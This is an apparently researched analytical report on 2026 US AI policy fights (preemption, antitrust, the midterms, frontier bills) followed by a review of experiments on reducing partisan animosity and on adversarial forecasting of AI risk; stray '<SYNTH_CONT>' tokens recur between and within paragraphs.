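According to Basu, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google all called for some restraint in September. To slow down, the labs needed the consent of rival firms and of the government, which enforces antitrust law.

On 18 September people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Such a claim doesn't require bad faith, because companies that sincerely fear a catastrophe can still break the law and harm their customers by agreeing to hold back products. But four executives may also reach the same view independently after reading about the same incidents.

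Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption can outlast the danger that justified it, and guidance can tell companies what is lawful without changing the law, so there are good reasons for that view whether or not the labs are sincere.

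Sacks's refusal is the clearest case of someone citing suspicion as the reason for rejecting a proposal. He said the companies wanted the waiver to form a cartel. But he had influence but no vote, and the experts' answers suggest that a waiver would have met resistance even without him.

Even without the waiver, OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development and paused the training of its most capable models, as Lau and colleagues report. But the labs still lacked a common limit that all of them would have to keep. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found in August that the labs' plans for superintelligence also conflicted over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. A lab that favors spreading it has little reason to accept a limit meant for containment.

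The labs may also have become more cautious about the law in October, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the subpoenas as part of a consumer protection investigation. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, so the labs would have to ask an agency that was investigating them which safety talks they could legally hold.

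### An accord two weeks after the "hoax"

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill in the Senate, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed their voluntary accord. Trump had posted 15 days earlier that the danger was a hoax. Musk, who had called the warnings a "psy op", and Johnson, who had been asking for such a meeting, stood beside Trump at the press briefing.

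Mutual suspicion did not stop these people from signing, and the trust game suggests why. A voluntary accord leaves a company that keeps its promises only slightly worse off if its rivals break theirs, so signing one takes little trust. The terms were also close to what accelerationists already wanted, since Johnson preferred that the labs police themselves. The accord is therefore good evidence that accusations don't prevent weak agreements, but not much evidence about whether they prevent strong ones.

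Critics had doubted voluntary measures before the signing. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, questioned whether the Treasury was protecting the financial system from cyberattacks that use AI. Semafor counted her among Democrats who did not think Trump's earlier voluntary order was enough. Advocacy groups pressed the White House to be more open about its framework, according to the IAPP.

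The government then took a firmer approach. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the official who had blamed a "deep-rooted ideology" for the safety campaign. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration as already, in effect, approving models before release.

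This could have happened without anyone changing their mind about the labs' motives. An official who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger has a good reason to want an outside auditor, and so does one who thinks it plays the danger down. Evidence about the technology is a more likely cause. In a July article, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted a marked shift among Trump officials after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence, in April. The coming election may also have mattered.

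### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in October, is the strongest candidate for an idea that suffered because of who wrote it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported the reaction on 20 October. Four days later, Axios described lawmakers' distrust of the industry's leaders under the headline "Washington's message to AI execs: please shut up".

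Companies often suggest wording to Congress, and the labs had sent comments on the Senate draft only weeks before. But once a company's text leaks, a senator who borrows a clause from it can expect to be accused of letting the company write the law. That gives members who might have accepted the clause from a colleague a reason to avoid it, even if they privately think it is sound.

Some of the suspicion may have been fair. Anthropic had objected to a continuing injunction power in the summer, so readers had reason to check whether its own bill was lenient on enforcement. A backlash can also come from people who would dislike the terms whoever proposed them. Separating distrust of the sponsor from dislike of the terms would require testing how people respond to the same text under a neutral sponsor's name, as in the experiments on reactive devaluation.

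Congress came closer to providing such a comparison in December, when members introduced or revised bills containing ideas that Amodei had supported in public, such as letting states go further than federal law and placing evaluators inside the labs. The lawmakers who sponsored these ideas do not appear to have been hurt by the association. But the bills differ from Anthropic's draft, and an election had changed who would hold power.

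### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres mattered a lot to them.

AI money did poorly in close races. Super PACs funded by the industry and its rivals spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026) describes the largest failures in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two groups linked to Leading the Future, which wants light rules and a single national standard, spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local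 ballot measures.

The results do not show that voters preferred Anthropic's side. Public First, the network that Anthropic helps to fund, called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, and the Republican defeat across the country explains those losses at least as well as voters' opinions about superintelligence. In the New York primary, the year's most expensive contest over AI, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

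White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in the combined $250 million that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent, most of it from crypto. Their candidates won safe races, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to losers. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, which is now weaker. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, so some of that fear may remain.

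The result gives safety advocates a reason to wait. A Democrat who disliked overriding state laws in September can expect a friendlier committee in January, so she now has less reason to accept a deal that trades those laws for federal testing. The lame-duck session is accelerationists' last chance to pass a national standard while Republicans control both chambers, so they should be willing to offer more than before.

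The new Democratic majority is too small to override a Trump veto on its own. Two thirds of the House is 290 votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate. Even an ordinary bill would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Anyone who wants a federal law before 2029 still has to offer the other party something.

The election also gave Democrats the power to investigate. On election night, Senator Ed Markey joked about planting "new forests" for all the subpoenas to come. Democrats have promised inquiries into AI companies, Nvidia's chips and the industry's ties to the White House. Documents from these inquiries could settle some of the accusations about motives, but inquiries meant mainly to embarrass the other side could deepen hostility.

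### Three bills without preemption

On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues described three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
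| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Federal safety standards, with a power to block release | A licence before any release | Power to block models, but no binding federal standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which comes close to the pacing Amodei asked for. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Sacks has long preferred liability to regulation, though he would dislike the rest of the bill. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem.

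The history of the FRONTIER Act is the best evidence of what had been blocking a deal. The first version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported in June that it would leave state laws on using AI in place and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules replacing the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Safety groups still objected. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking.

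Obernolte seems to have joined the bargain to get the national standard. He and Trahan had worked together for months, so he probably did not suddenly discover that she was insincere. This is only one case, and he could have had other reasons, such as not wanting to join a Democratic bill just after his party's defeat.

### How much is left for motives to explain?

Federal preemption of state AI laws seems to have been the main obstacle in Congress. The moratorium, the Senate draft and the original FRONTIER Act all included it, and each time some people who otherwise liked the measure rejected it for that reason. Bullock called the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, the best framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. His praise makes it unlikely that he opposed the bill because of who wrote it.

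The election calendar was a real constraint in September, but it explains less than lawmakers suggested. If it had been the main problem, the bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune should have revived after the campaign, but it was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues listed a month after the vote. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the lame-duck session is short and the Democratic victory also changed the bargaining.

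Different estimates of the danger matter at nearly every stage. Johnson thought the fears overstated, while Hawley and Blumenthal thought recent incidents had settled the question. Evidence about what AI systems had done seems to have moved people more than reassurances about motives, as one would expect if they mainly disagreed about forecasts. Bristow and colleagues noted that these estimates also affect how readily each side suspects the other.

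The same accusations circulated in the states, where fewer people had to agree, but they did not stop California or Florida from acting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that sets up independent organisations to assess new frontier models and another that creates a register of AI auditors, the IAPP reports. Florida, which Republicans govern, asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Congress was different mainly because it needs both parties and a president to agree.

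Accusations of bad faith could matter most when someone with a veto believes them. Suppose, for illustration, that a Senate bill had a 50% chance of getting an agreed text, then a 60% chance of passing the Senate, a 30% chance of a vote in the House and a 20% chance of the president's signature. It would become law about 2% of the time. If perfect trust among the negotiators raised the first figure to 80%, the bill's chance of becoming law would rise only to about 3%. If the president also stopped believing in a conspiracy and became twice as likely to sign, it would rise to nearly 6%, about three times the original chance, but the bill would still be very likely to fail.

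Accusations of bad faith therefore played a secondary role in these cases. They probably hardened Trump's opposition, gave Sacks his argument against a waiver and hurt Anthropic's draft, but there is no good evidence that any of the failed deals would have gone through without them. Public records miss bargains that people never proposed for fear of looking naive or bought. A senator who privately distrusts a lab may also find it more polite to say that a standard is too weak. The true effect could therefore be larger than public statements suggest, but preemption and the president's opposition would have been formidable obstacles even without the accusations.

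The next Congress will allow a better test of whether the terms or suspicion blocked a deal. If Trahan again offers a limited override of state laws and Obernolte returns with enough Republicans to pass it, the terms were the problem. Suspicion will deserve more of the blame if Republicans refuse the national standard they have asked for since 2025, saying they cannot trust the people now offering it.

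## What reduces hostility between political opponents, and how long does it last?

Suspicion alone did not defeat the AI bills of 2025 and 2026, but it probably hardened some of the people who could block them. Anyone who wants a deal therefore has a reason to ask what makes opponents less hostile. Researchers have tested dozens of ways to reduce hostility, nearly always on ordinary Democrats and Republicans, so applying their results to the AI camps is an inference. Many of these researchers call affective polarization *partisan animosity*, and they usually measure it with a feeling thermometer.

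### Twenty-five treatments in one experiment

A megastudy tests many treatments at once, on the same kind of participants and with the same questions, so researchers can compare the results directly. For the largest one on this subject, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues put out an open call for short treatments that could be given in an online survey. They received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries and chose 25 with help from a panel of 29 researchers and practitioners. Eighteen of the 25 had not appeared in earlier research.

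The researchers randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to a treatment or a control condition. They measured animosity by averaging participants' ratings of the other party on a feeling thermometer with how they divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger who supported it. People who received no treatment scored 68.1 out of 100 for animosity and gave the stranger 17.6 cents.

Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced animosity. The average fall was 5.0 points, which would undo about eight years of the recent rise in Americans' dislike of the other party. Participants also gave the stranger 2.2 cents more of their own money. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest treatments.

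| What participants did | Fall in animosity (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Watched pairs of British people bond despite political disagreements | 10.5 |
| Read that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of polarization | 10.2 |
| Read that Democrats and Republicans share a national identity | 9.2 |
| Watched people describe what others may miss about them | 9.0 |
| Saw how much the parties' supporters agree on eight policies | 3.4 |
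| Read that opponents hold their views because of personal suffering | 2.1 |
| Imagined their own views if they had been born into other circumstances | 1.8 |
| Read that their own party would dominate politics for years | None |

The treatments that reduced hostility most showed people likeable individuals from the other side or reminded them of an identity they shared with it. Information about agreement on policy reduced hostility about a third as much. People who read that their own side was winning became no friendlier to the other side, so safety advocates who feel more secure after the Democratic victory in November may be no warmer towards accelerationists.

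About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of the participants again to follow up ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. Six of the ten still had a detectable effect. On average, 32% of the original effect remained.

### How quickly people return to where they were

The megastudy's follow-up was biased towards finding lasting effects, because the researchers mostly chose treatments that had worked well. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment moved people 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, much as in the megastudy. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), an account from Westwood's university, 75% of the gain disappeared within a week and nearly all of it within two. That leaves about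 1.4 points after a week.

Holliday and colleagues found that neither combining several treatments nor repeating a treatment produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting reduction in animosity. About 3,500 people took part in the experiment on combining treatments and more than 5,000 in the one on repeating them.

Voelkel and colleagues hoped that repeated exposure might make the effects last, and these results count against that. But they had in mind larger interventions than a second survey, such as changes to what social media feeds promote or how politicians talk. Nobody has run an experiment on that scale.

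Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, argues that the effects fade because a one-off treatment makes certain thoughts easier to recall for a while but doesn't change people's long-standing dispositions. For example, a Republican who has just watched a film about a decent Democrat will have that person in mind when he answers survey questions about Democrats, but a week later he will be thinking of whichever Democrats were in the news.

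Westwood puts more of the blame on politicians and media companies, who gain votes and viewers from outrage. He describes attempts to change individuals as fighting "a powerful, unending tide." In his view, treatments fade because people go back to the same politicians and broadcasts. Both explanations could be true, and neither experiment distinguished between them.

A two-week effect would be hard to put to use in the AI dispute. The Senate's talks on an AI bill lasted months, so a treatment given when they began would have worn off long before they stalled. The people making the accusations are also among the most prominent in the dispute, and they post daily.

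*Interventions to Reduce Animosity*, a review, sorts possible remedies by whether they act on people's thoughts, relationships or institutions. Researchers know least about the institutional remedies, which are hard to test because an experimenter can show a video to half of a sample but can't change Congress for only half of a country. In *What to do about polarization?*, van Eck, Meyer and Brüggemann (2026) reviewed the social science literature and found that most of it studies polarization itself rather than how to reduce it, even though it offers plenty of advice on reducing it.

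### Correcting beliefs about the other side

People who think their opponents plan to harm them have a reason to strike first. If they are wrong, telling them the truth might remove that reason. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on Americans' beliefs about their political opponents' support for violence. An earlier version of the paper gives a total of 4,741 participants across the studies.

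Researchers first asked partisans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the other party did. Their guesses about the other party were between 245% and 442% too high. If the true level were 5 on a scale of 100, the guesses would be between 17 and 27. Democrats and Republicans were equally wrong.

Mernyk and colleagues then showed some participants their own guess beside the true figure. Those participants supported violence less than people who saw no figures, and the effect was largest among those whose guesses were furthest off. A month later, participants who had seen the figures were still less willing to take part in violence. Few effects in this literature last that long. A plausible reason is that participants had learned a fact they could remember, whereas a warm feeling fades unless something sustains it.

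One of the two experiments used only strong partisans, and people who say they would never join in violence may still do so. The researchers also did not pay participants for accurate guesses. A prize for accuracy changed people's answers in the study by Waytz and colleagues, so some of the exaggeration may have come from careless guessing.

The correction didn't change how much people disliked the other party, and other corrections have had uneven effects. For *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information*, researchers gave people accurate information about their opponents' views on abortion, the Amazon and affirmative action around Brazil's 2022 elections. Of the two corrections about affirmative action, only the one on racial quotas detectably changed affective polarization, and only on one measure. In the megastudy, a treatment similar to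 Lees and Cikara's correction reduced animosity by only two or three points.

One treatment in the megastudy resembled correcting a belief about bad faith. Participants estimated how readily supporters of the other party would accept disasters, such as large numbers of Covid-19 deaths, if these improved their party's chances of winning the next election. They then learned that the average opponent would not accept them. This lowered animosity by more than 5 points, making it one of the more effective treatments, but it also slightly raised participants' support for undemocratic acts by their own party. Three other treatments backfired in the same way, and Voelkel and colleagues found no single cause. People who stop fearing ruthless opponents may feel freer to break the rules themselves, though the study did not test this.

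An equivalent for AI would show accelerationists how many safety advocates privately doubt their own warnings, and show safety advocates how many accelerationists privately expect a catastrophe. It would need accurate figures, which don't exist yet.

### Explaining opponents instead of blaming them

Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, start from the idea that partisans dislike their opponents because they blame those opponents for their beliefs. Participants read about how one opponent had come to their views, along with a message that unique experiences shape everyone's political views and that future experiences can change those views. In two experiments, this reduced cold feelings among both Democrats and Republicans. In two more, Democrats became more compassionate, while Republicans felt less anger, disgust and contempt but did not feel more compassion.

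*Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a later review, argues that many successful treatments work by changing how much people blame their opponents or how they express that blame. If that is right, treatments that change beliefs about motives should be among the most effective. The megastudy gives the idea only weak support, since participants who imagined being born into other circumstances, or who read about their opponents' suffering, felt barely warmer toward the other side.

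Explaining opponents' beliefs by their life histories can lead people to stop blaming them, but also to stop listening to their arguments. Karpf, for example, describes AI insiders as sincere Rationalists and disbelieves them for that reason. In AI policy, where the camps mainly disagree about forecasts and causes, this could do more harm than good.

### Conversations between opponents

Dartmouth reports that Holliday and his co-authors consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, though hard to extend to many people. Its effects depend heavily on the topic discussed. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans they did not know for video calls of about 12 minutes.

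In their first experiment, all 478 participants described their idea of a perfect day to a partner on a call. The researchers told only some of the pairs that they supported different parties. The calls were otherwise the same, so comparing the two groups showed the effect of knowingly talking to an opponent. People who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the thermometer than people who didn't. They were also more likely to think those voters respected them, an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. Both effects were gone three months later.

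In the second experiment, with 338 people, the perfect-day calls again increased warmth. Some new pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other one. Neither conversation produced a detectable increase in warmth. People who had exchanged praise of their own parties also felt less listened to, by 0.67 standard deviations.

Calls in which partners exchanged criticisms of each other's party lasted about 18 minutes, four minutes longer than the others, and participants came away more convinced that talking across party lines mattered. In recordings, Santoro and Broockman heard many participants agree with their partner's criticisms of their own party. They suggest that hearing an opponent concede a fault may have contradicted the stereotype that the other side are fanatics.

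In public debates about AI, each side usually makes its own case, which most resembles the conversation in the experiment that left people feeling unheard. The experiment gives some reason to try having each side concede points to the other instead. An accelerationist might concede that investors have a stake in loose rules, and a safety advocate that some of the movement's predictions are hard to test. Nobody has tested this approach with the AI camps.

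The people in these experiments had also agreed to talk. The researchers invited 4,506 people to the first one, and 478 ended up in a conversation. Some dropped out for technical reasons or because no partner was free, but people who hate talking to strangers could easily stay away. The results are weaker in ordinary online discussion. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes a study on Reddit in which researchers tried to draw more people into political threads and found no change in affective polarization.

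### Arguing with a partisan chatbot

In conversations between people, it is hard to tell whether a partner's party or opinion affects hostility, since the two usually go together. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to separate them in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans each chose a political issue and wrote down their view of it. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

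The researchers expected conversations to matter most when people talked with an opponent who agreed with them or an ally who disagreed, because a mismatch between party and opinion would give them a reason to think again. They expected less from conversations with an opponent who disagreed, which would tell people nothing new.

Affective polarization here meant the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points before the chat. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among people whose chatbot was from the other party but agreed with them, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. It was 3.1 points smaller among people whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed with them, mostly because they felt colder towards their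 own party. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed also seemed to reduce the gap, by 3.0 points, but that effect disappeared among people who had correctly noticed which side the chatbot took.

Opinions on the chosen issue didn't shift much. People who met an agreeing opponent also thought the other party's position was closer to their own, by 11.3 points. But when 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all the differences between the groups had disappeared. People who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, which may discourage people from choosing to have them.

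Some political opponents already agree about AI. For a Democrat who fears AI, one such opponent is Mike Rogers, the Trump ally who said that Amodei's warning had convinced him. If the experiment carries over, an endorsement like his should do more for relations between the parties than another Democrat's speech. Hearing an ally disagree looks less useful to a negotiator, because someone who grows cooler towards her own camp scores as less polarized without becoming any more willing to deal with the other one.

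### Leaders who get along

Most people will never talk with a prominent opponent, but they can watch their leaders do it. Huddy and Yair (2020), in *Reducing Affective Polarization*, asked whether followers care more about how leaders treat each other or about whether leaders reach agreements. They wrote a false news story in which Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, then the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, met in a Washington restaurant. In some versions they laughed and hugged, and in others they swore and argued. Huddy and Yair separately varied whether the two leaders agreed to compromise on immigration.

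In the first experiment, with 290 people, readers of the friendly version rated the other party 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (37% of a standard deviation) than readers who learned nothing about the leaders' manner. The hostile version had no detectable effect, perhaps because readers expected hostility, and neither did compromise. In the second experiment, with 647 people, readers of the friendly version rated the other party 0.04 higher than readers of the hostile one. Compromise again had no detectable effect, whichever party made the concession.

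Readers at least partly noticed the compromise. They rated the other party's position on the border wall as more moderate when its leader compromised, but they didn't like the party any better. Huddy and Yair describe another experiment, by the political scientist Rasmus Skytte, in which agreement on policy did reduce polarization, so the question isn't settled. Huddy and Yair also measured feelings only right after people read the story, so their study doesn't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

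If the same pattern holds in the AI dispute, a law accepted by both camps would not by itself reconcile them. Suspicion did fade at Lake Tahoe after a negotiated plan, but the opponents there spent years dealing with each other under its terms, which readers of a news story do not.

A friendly dinner between Sacks and Amodei might improve their followers' feelings toward the other side more than another exchange of insults would worsen them, because everyone already expects the insults. But unlike the parties that Schumer and McConnell led, safety advocates have no acknowledged leader, and those who already think Anthropic has sold out might take the dinner as proof.

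### A shared identity or a shared threat

The idea behind shared identity is that people favour their own group, so a Republican should feel less hostile towards a Democrat if he thinks of her as a fellow American. In the megastudy, the two treatments that emphasised a shared identity lowered animosity by 9.2 and 10.2 points.

The AI camps could find such an identity, but the stronger of the two treatments fits them badly. It tells people that they belong to a tired majority whom the media have been dividing. The most committed safety advocates and accelerationists are the ones arguing, and most of them are not tired of it. The treatment might suit voters or legislators with no fixed view of AI much better. Like the correction about opportunism, the treatment also raised support for undemocratic practices.

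Appealing to a common enemy seems to reduce hostility less than appealing to a common identity. One video in the megastudy told participants that the superrich were the shared opponent of most Democrats and Republicans, and it lowered animosity by less than 2 points. Anger at technology billionaires may therefore do little to make left and right like each other, although people who dislike each other can still vote together against a data centre.

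Fear of a common danger had mixed results. Participants watched scenes of repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Their support for undemocratic practices fell by 4.7 points, but their support for violence rose by 2.3 points. The most conservative Republicans accounted for that rise, possibly because many of them regard the Capitol riot as a legitimate protest.

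Safety advocates sometimes hope that the common threat of human extinction will unite people, but it can unite only those who believe in it. Most accelerationists don't, and many see the warnings themselves as the threat, so a frightening video about AI could affect them much as the Capitol footage affected those Republicans.

### Does less dislike change what people do?

Two papers in 2023 challenged many scholars' assumption that partisans who disliked each other less would also be readier to compromise and quicker to punish politicians on their own side who broke the rules. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood changed how much participants disliked the other party and measured the effects. Dislike affected how people treated one another personally, but it had no detectable effect on their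 support for democratic norms or bipartisan lawmaking, or on whether they took up their party's positions.

Jan Voelkel and co-authors similarly found, in *Interventions Reducing Affective Polarization Do Not Necessarily Improve Anti-Democratic Attitudes*, that reducing dislike of the other party did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic candidates or partisan violence. They tested three treatments, all of which reduced dislike: thinking about a friend from the other party, learning what its supporters really thought about a policy, and watching a film about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain. The film experiment had 4,023 participants, and the comparison group watched a history of neckties, according to the Polarization Research Lab.

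Santoro and Broockman help to explain why. For a friendly conversation to change someone's politics, warmth towards the other party's voters would have to spread to its politicians, and from there to views about compromise and democratic rules. In their experiments, people who had enjoyed talking about a perfect day felt warmer towards the other party's voters, but no reliably warmer towards its politicians and no more supportive of bipartisan lawmaking.

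This is discouraging for anyone who wants to change the AI dispute through the public, because the dispute's best-known antagonists are a few executives, investors and officials. It matters less for negotiators. If a Senate aide comes to like the lab lobbyist she negotiates with, that feeling doesn't need to extend to anyone else, because the lobbyist is the person she has to deal with.

The megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues is partial evidence against the sceptics' view. Across the 25 treatments it tested, those that lowered animosity more also tended to do more to lower opposition to cooperation between the parties (a correlation of 0.60) and support for undemocratic candidates (0.56). Six treatments significantly reduced support for such candidates, including the four that lowered animosity most. Earlier researchers may have found no such effect because their treatments were too weak.

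The sceptics were right about other attitudes. The correlation with support for undemocratic practices was 0.25, and the correlation with support for violence was close to zero. Researchers and practitioners had predicted about 0.5 for both.

Even the 0.60 is hard to interpret. An article saying that Democrats and Republicans share a national identity might make readers warmer and also make them think that politicians should work together, without either change causing the other. The question about cooperation was also very general, asking how much people would like to see representatives of the two parties work together. Voters who like cooperation in general can still reject the particular bill that results from it. Participants without any treatment scored only 20.9 out of 100 for opposition, so most of them already liked the idea.

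The correction tested by Mernyk and colleagues reduced support for violence without reducing dislike, because it addressed the belief that made violence seem reasonable. A negotiator in AI disputes might do better to address specific beliefs than to try to reduce dislike. In the trust game, evidence that the other side would keep a bargain can help even if both sides still detest each other.

Keskintürk questions whether reducing hostility should be the goal at all. People disagree about politics because they want different societies, and he thinks institutions should channel that conflict productively instead of trying to eliminate it.

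### Which outcomes the experimenters measured

The megastudy measured the most outcomes. For each one, the table gives the average score of untreated participants, where higher is worse, and how many of the 25 treatments significantly improved it.

| Outcome | Average without treatment (0 to 100) | Treatments that improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 |
| Distrust of people in general | 53.5 | 11 |
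| Support for undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 6 |
| Biased judgement of politicised facts | 51.6 | 5 |
| Avoiding personal contact with opponents | 30.7 | 12 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 20.9 | 6 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 |

Sharing 50 cents with a stranger is the only item here in which participants gave anything up. The rest are survey answers. None of the studies directly measured whether people believed the other side was sincere. The closest measure is Huddy and Yair's question about whether people trusted the other party to do what is right for the country. That trust rose by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the party's leader was friendly.

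None of these experimenters measured whether anyone joined a policy coalition or stayed in one. They didn't offer participants a specific bargain, such as federal testing in exchange for preemption, to see who would sign, or follow a group of allies through a lost vote or a public insult to see who left. The participants were members of the public with no coalition to leave, except in one correction experiment on legislators.

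## What could hold an AI policy coalition together?

The treatments that researchers tested on ordinary partisans mostly wore off within weeks, and nobody checked whether they kept allies together. An AI policy coalition would be a much smaller group of lawmakers, company lobbyists, campaigners and officials. Its members would meet repeatedly and could put promises in writing, and some would lose money or influence if those promises were not kept. Some methods suit such groups, but the evidence for each is thin, and little of it comes from people who negotiate AI policy.

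### Telling lawmakers what the other party's voters think

Lawmakers, like ordinary partisans, may be more willing to break the rules if they expect the other side to, and a pollster can correct that belief if it is wrong. Druckman, Kang and colleagues tried this with 534 state legislators in the summer of 2022 (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, 2023). On scales from 0 to 100, the legislators rated how much they disliked the other party, how much they supported undemocratic practices such as rejecting the result of an election their party had lost, and how justified they thought violence by their own side was.

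Before giving their own views, the legislators guessed how an average voter would answer. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to guess about their own party's voters or the other party's, and randomly chose which legislators would then see the true figure.

The legislators scored 11 on support for undemocratic practices, and the public scored 26. But the legislators guessed that the other party's voters would score 48 and their own party's voters only 19. Seeing the true figure for the other party lowered the legislators' own support for such practices from 11.3 to 7.8. Their dislike of the other party fell from 64.4 to 59.6, a drop just short of statistically significant, and their support for violence didn't change detectably. The correction had a larger effect on legislators whose guesses had been further off.

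Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the people who would vote on an AI bill, but only 7.8% of the legislators invited took part. They gave their own views moments after seeing the correction, so nobody knows whether its effect lasted. The correction was also about voters, while a senator deciding whether to trust a bargain cares more about the other party's senators. Druckman and colleagues suspect that beliefs about voters and beliefs about legislators are correlated, but they had no data on what legislators think of each other.

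Competing information is probably the biggest obstacle to correcting misperceptions. In a later experiment, Druckman (2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information (*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*). A Senate aide working on AI routinely hears competing claims about the other side. For corrections to work in Washington, someone the aide already trusts would probably have to repeat them during the talks, though nobody has tested this.

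### Opponents who forecast together

Adversarial collaboration takes more effort than reading a figure. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe it as a way for investigators with clashing models to resolve scientific conflicts by designing studies that test their competing predictions. It could help a coalition by showing each side that the other has reasons for its views and identifying evidence that both would accept.

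The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran such a project on AI risk in April and May 2023. In 2022, it had held a tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers suspected the two groups hadn't engaged closely enough, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact.

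*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project, and its staff recommended the first candidates for this second group.

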